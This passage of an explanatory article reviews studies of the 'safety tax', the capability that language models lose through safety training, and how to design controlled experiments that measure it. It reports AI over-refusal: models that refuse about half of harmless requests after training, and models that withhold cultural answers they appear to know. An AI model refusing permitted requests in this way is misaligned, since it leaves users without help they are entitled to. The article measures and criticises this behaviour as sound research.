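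| Differences between developers drive the result | Compare models within developers and resample whole developers | The sign changes within developers, or the interval includes zero |
| Chance produced a pattern in a few models | Compare the correlation with the threshold for that number of models | The correlation falls short of the threshold |
| A study treats a non-significant result as proof of no trade-off | Run an equivalence test | The 90% interval extends beyond the smallest correlation that matters |

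## Experiments that measure the cost of safety directly

To measure how much capability a particular model would lose if it became safer, a researcher can copy the model, give only one copy safety training, and compare the two. The copies are identical before that point, so any difference comes from the later training or from chance. A correlation across existing models, even a sound one, can't isolate this loss, because those models differ in much besides their safety training.

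### What a sound experiment needs

Both copies should start from the same checkpoint, a saved version of the model's parameters. The second copy is the control. It should train for just as long as the first, but on neutral data such as ordinary questions with helpful answers. Further training of any kind can overwrite skills that a model already has, so

change after safety training = effect of further training + effect of the safety content

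change in the control = effect of further training.

The safety tax is the control's capability score minus that of the safety-trained copy. In the first section's example, a model's score fell from 70 to 66, which looked like a tax of four points. If the control also falls, to 67, the safety content accounts for only one point of the drop, and gentler training settings might recover the other three. If the control rises to 72, the tax is six points.

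The capability test should contain only questions that no safety rule covers, such as algebra problems. Otherwise, knowledge that was removed on purpose counts as lost capability, as happened with the virology questions in MMLU.

Refusals and wrong answers need separate counts. If R is the share of questions that a model refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest,

share answered correctly = (1 − R) × a.

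Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right before training and 72% after. If it now refuses 10% of them, its accuracy on the rest is still 80%, so the drop probably comes from the refusals and not from a loss of skill. If it refuses none, it has become worse at the task.

Chance also affects training, for instance through the order of the examples, so each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is 1 point, it takes about 16 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point tax, while a ten-point tax would be obvious in almost any pair of runs.

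Testing a safety training method at a single strength gives only one point on its frontier between safety and accuracy. Suppose one method produces 97% safe answers with 58% accuracy, and another produces 90% safe answers with 66% accuracy. The second is more accurate, but the first, applied less strongly, might also produce 90% safe answers, with 68% accuracy. To find out which method preserves more accuracy, the researcher has to train with each at several strengths and compare accuracy at equal levels of safety.

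### Choosing the best checkpoint

Choosing the starting checkpoint by its test score can lead to a lower score on a later test, even without safety training. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true score of 70, on a benchmark with a standard error of 1 point. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint scores about 71.9. On new questions it scores 70 on average, about 1.9 points lower. If the developer does safety training between the two tests, this drop looks like a safety tax.

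The expected fall is 1.2 points for the best of five checkpoints and 2.5 for the best of 100. It is smaller if some checkpoints really are better, because part of the winner's lead is then real. When true scores vary as much as the errors do, the expected fall for the best of 20 is 1.3 points.

Retesting the starting checkpoint on new questions removes the bias. So does comparing against a neutral control, because the control starts from the same lucky checkpoint. Selection can also hide a loss of capability. A researcher who saves 20 checkpoints during safety training and reports only the best may add 1.9 points to the safety-trained model's score.

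### Early results depended on model size

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for an alignment tax in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Instead of training, they used a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models do worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models do better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size, but formatting changes affected the score much more than the prompt did.

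The experiment tested each model with and without the prompt, so differences between models can't explain these results. Askell and colleagues suspect that the prompt confused the small models, but they didn't test whether a neutral prompt of the same length, 4,600 words, would have done the same.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured the effects of training models with rewards based on which answers people preferred. Small models suffered "severe" losses on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before the training when they were given no worked examples, and equally well when they were given some. But the training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so gains from rewarding helpfulness could hide losses from rewarding harmlessness. The paper suggests, for example,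 that programming improved because the models followed instructions better.

Larger models can lose skills too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a later study by Yong Lin and others, in which the same kind of training reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they found was to merge the models from before and after training. Merging them in different proportions could also trace a trade-off frontier with little compute.

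### Large losses in reasoning models

Recent work on the safety tax mostly concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three of these, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. They compared two sets of training data. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. SafeChain contains long deliberations that another model wrote. The table gives accuracy on GPQA and the share of 1,000 new harmful requests that the models answered harmfully.

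| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 58.6% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy after SafeChain | 51.5% | 54.5% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy after DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| Harmful answers before | 60.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% |
| Harmful answers after SafeChain | 30.8% | 42.1% | 30.5% |
| Harmful answers after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, below the 65.2% that the underlying model scored before reasoning training. Neither chance nor the choice of checkpoint could plausibly produce losses this large.

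The SafeChain losses are less certain. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. But the GPQA test used here has only 198 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about five points if the errors are independent. s1.1-32B lost an average of 7.1 points over three tests, but nearly half of that comes from three answers on AIME, a mathematics competition whose 30 problems count as much in the average as the 500 problems in another test.

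Huang and colleagues had no neutral control. A good control for DirectRefusal would pair harmless questions with an equally short thought and a direct answer. If a model trained on this data lost as much accuracy, the cause would be learning to skip reasoning rather than learning to refuse harmful requests. They also counted refusals and wrong answers together, so a model that responded to an algebra problem with "I should not answer this question!" would have been marked wrong.

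### Changing the training data

Safety training data usually come from other models or from people. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that imitating this unfamiliar text caused the damage to reasoning. They had the smaller s1.1-7B rephrase each chain of thought and response, then trained it on the result. They kept the original if the new version was too long or only commented on the task.

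In the table, accuracy is the average over four tests, and the safety score is the average share of safe responses on three others.

| Training data for s1.1-7B | Accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, reworded | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
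| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3% | 98.4% |

For R1-ACT, rewording recovered 21 points of accuracy at the same safety score. The requests were the same, so most of the original loss came from how the responses were worded. The DirectRefusal comparison is harder to interpret because the safety score also fell, by eight points on one of its three tests. Rewording also replaces one fixed sentence with varied text, so the benefit may come from variety or length as much as from familiarity.

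Xie and colleagues support their explanation with another experiment. As they used more of the original DirectRefusal data, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less accurate and less similar to its earlier answers. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that starts getting problems wrong will give different answers whatever the reason.

Refusals may account for part of the lost accuracy. Before safety training, the model answered every harmless request in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, it answered only half of them. Xie and colleagues found that the trained model kept repeating stock phrases from that data, and they attribute the low word overlap between its old and new answers to mathematics problems to this repetition. If they are right, some of the "wrong" answers in mathematics were refusals. In their main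 experiments, they neither counted these refusals separately nor included a neutral control.

### Rewarding safety and reasoning together

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of harmful requests and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models learned first by imitation and then from rewards. Programs checked mathematical answers and ran code, while GPT-4o graded responses to harmful requests.

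Their method also changes the training steps themselves. Let s be the change in parameters that improves safety fastest and r the change that improves reasoning fastest. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r.

For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8), then s′ = (0, 0.8). This removes the part of the safety step that would have harmed reasoning and keeps the rest. Sun and colleagues prove that any remaining loss of reasoning reward comes only from terms that depend on the square of the step size, so it is small when the steps are small.

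Average accuracy over five tests barely changed, although safety improved greatly.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

Scores on individual tests changed in ways the averages don't show. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and gained a little on three of the other tests.

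A neutral control matters even more here, because the training included mathematics, programming and other ordinary problems that teach the skills the tests measure. The main comparison, however, is with the untouched model. If a copy trained only on the ordinary problems had gained three points, safety training would have lowered accuracy by about three points, even though the main comparison showed no change. The ordinary problems probably do offset some loss, because without them the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench.

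The method also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On three tests of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7% before training and 47.7% after, or 22.3% if the training data included similar requests. The accuracy in the table seems to belong to the version that refuses 47.7%, because that version's safety scores match those in the main results. A model can thus keep its skill at mathematics while refusing nearly half of these requests.

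### Cultural knowledge that models withhold

Refusals are also the main subject of Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For instance, a model might have to say how an average Egyptian would rate the importance of family. They classed 47 questions as benign and 29 as sensitive, including ones on domestic violence and LGBTQ+ acceptance, and the other 788 as moderate. Their safety tax is

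refusal rate on sensitive questions − refusal rate on benign questions.

This measures how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions, not how much knowledge it has lost. The average difference was 7.3 percentage points across all 26 models and 11.5 points (23.9% versus 12.4%) among those that had completed their developers' training.

Some of those refusals were actually answers. A small model had labelled the responses, and it often misjudged those that began by disclaiming any specific data and then gave an estimate. When three people read 500 responses labelled as refusals, they found that 136 contained an answer. Zahraei and colleagues then used a rule-based screen to find similar cases among all 218,901 labelled refusals. In the sample of 500, the readers had found an answer in 89% of the responses that the screen flagged.

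After this correction, the average tax fell from 7.3 to 6.2 points, and the number of models with a positive tax fell from 21 to 19 of the 26. The tax fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. These two changes alone would have lowered the average by 1.3 points, more than the actual drop of 1.1, so the tax of the other 24 models rose slightly on average. The overall finding still holds, but a study of FANAR alone would have reported a large tax that was almost entirely due to labelling error.

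Zahraei and colleagues argue that models still have the knowledge they refuse to share, an effect they call the "alignment veto". When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers just before its first word and calculated the average answer. They scored accuracy as

1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option).

On sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers that models gave freely. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of 23 models with alignment training.

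This comparison favours the withheld answers because it compares an average over several options with a single choice. Suppose the options run from 1 to 4 and the survey average is 2.6. A model that answers "4" scores 0.53, while a model with no relevant information that spreads its probability evenly averages 2.5 and scores 0.97. Zahraei and colleagues also compared whole distributions and again found the withheld ones closer to the survey, but spread-out probabilities can have an advantage there too.

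They point out that the gap did not appear on moderate questions, as it should have if it were a general artifact. But another of their tests suggests that the withheld knowledge is limited. In most models, the hidden probabilities favoured the majority answer of the country in question only slightly, if at all, over the majority answers of other countries.

The evidence that models withhold answers is stronger than the evidence that those answers are accurate. Zahraei and colleagues could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by strengthening or removing a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. When they removed the pattern, the model gave the answer its hidden probabilities had favoured.

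They also followed OLMo-32B, an open model, through its training. Refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after it learned to imitate good responses to 18.6% after training on preferences and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. This fits a growing reluctance to answer better than a loss of knowledge. However, each stage trained the model on more than safety, and there was no neutral control. The model had also refused 20.5% of the questions before the three stages, so safety training can't explain every refusal.

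### Costs that differ between languages

A model can also become less useful while still answering every question. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare responses from four safety-trained models with responses from versions of those models that had their refusal mechanism removed. The requests sounded risky but were harmless, and came in English and several other languages. The paper defines "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the modified version wins, so 50% means no difference.

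On OR-Bench's hard set, the hardest of the three tests, differences in cost between languages closely followed differences in refusals. On the two easier tests they mostly didn't. For Gemma-3 on the ordinary OR-Bench requests, the cost was 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean, but the safety-trained version refused only 1% of the English requests and 6% of the Korean ones, and the other version refused none. When both versions answered, the judge usually preferred one because it was more practical or more complete, and a study that counted only refusals would miss these differences.

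The word "cost" is misleading for many of these results. In 76 of the 96 combinations of model, test and language that Yoon and colleagues report, the figure is below 50%, so the judge preferred the safety-trained version overall. With a figure of 33.0% for Korean, safety training still appeared to help Korean users, but less than it helped English ones.

Removing the refusal mechanism may itself have damaged the models, which would make the capability loss from safety training look smaller than it is. On ordinary tests in several languages, the safety-trained versions mostly scored higher than the versions without the mechanism, by up to 4.8 points. Yoon and colleagues' caption describes these positive differences as losses from safety training, but they are the safety-trained model's score minus the other model's.

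To avoid this problem, they trained two new models from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both training mixtures contained the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One added 20,000 more examples of the same kind, and the other added 20,000 safety examples in English. The first model is the only real neutral-data control in the experiments described here.

| Language | Comparisons won by the model without safety data |
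|---|---|
| English | 57.9% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% |
| Chinese | 41.5% |
| Arabic | 41.4% |
| Thai | 39.5% |

Safety training made responses less helpful in English and more helpful in the other four languages. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because the new models often wrote it incoherently. With 300 requests per language, the English figure has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the drop is probably real, but they did only one training run of each kind. The two sets of 20,000 examples also differ in language, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the safety content.

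English had the highest cost in both models, as Yoon and colleagues had found in the larger Qwen3-32B. But English had the lowest average cost in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, and those results support their main conclusion that the cost is higher for speakers of other languages. The controlled experiment doesn't test that conclusion.

### One recipe or every recipe

Huang and colleagues write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, although they restrict this claim to the kind of training they studied. The survey, which defines the safety tax as inevitable, notes that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. Finding many training recipes that cause a loss does not rule out one that causes a smaller loss, but a single recipe without any loss disproves the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable for that model and those tests.

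Xie and colleagues may have found one. They repeated their experiment with QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the reworded DirectRefusal data, the safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. Using the same method with the original data didn't change the scores on any of the three safety tests, so that run may have failed, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the untouched model. The result still lacks a repeat with other seeds and a count of refused harmless requests.

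A developer could also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a detector of unusual inputs could reject most harmful requests after seeing few or no examples of them. The filter can't change the model's skill at algebra, so the only losses are the harmless requests it blocks and the time it takes to run. On cultural questions, too, GPT-5 combined almost no excess refusals with the highest accuracy on sensitive questions of any model that Zahraei and colleagues tested.

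To support the claim that no training recipe can beat a certain limit, researchers would need to show that many different methods, each well tuned and compared with a neutral control, reach the same frontier, and that larger models and more training do not move it. At a true limit, the changes that improve safety and reasoning fastest would also point in exactly opposite directions, so the correction that Sun and colleagues use would remove the safety step entirely. Even that would rule out only small improvements to one model, because a model trained differently from the start might do better.

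The strongest support would be an argument about the task itself, like the proof that limits robust accuracy when a classifier can't tell two kinds of input apart. Such an argument can be made for borderline requests. If 5% of the people who send a request in the same words mean harm, a model that sees only those words has to treat everyone alike. Refusing would stop the 5% but fail the other 95%. Better training can't remove the conflict, though information about who is asking could. None of these studies offers a comparable argument for mathematics or programming, where most problems look nothing like a harmful request.
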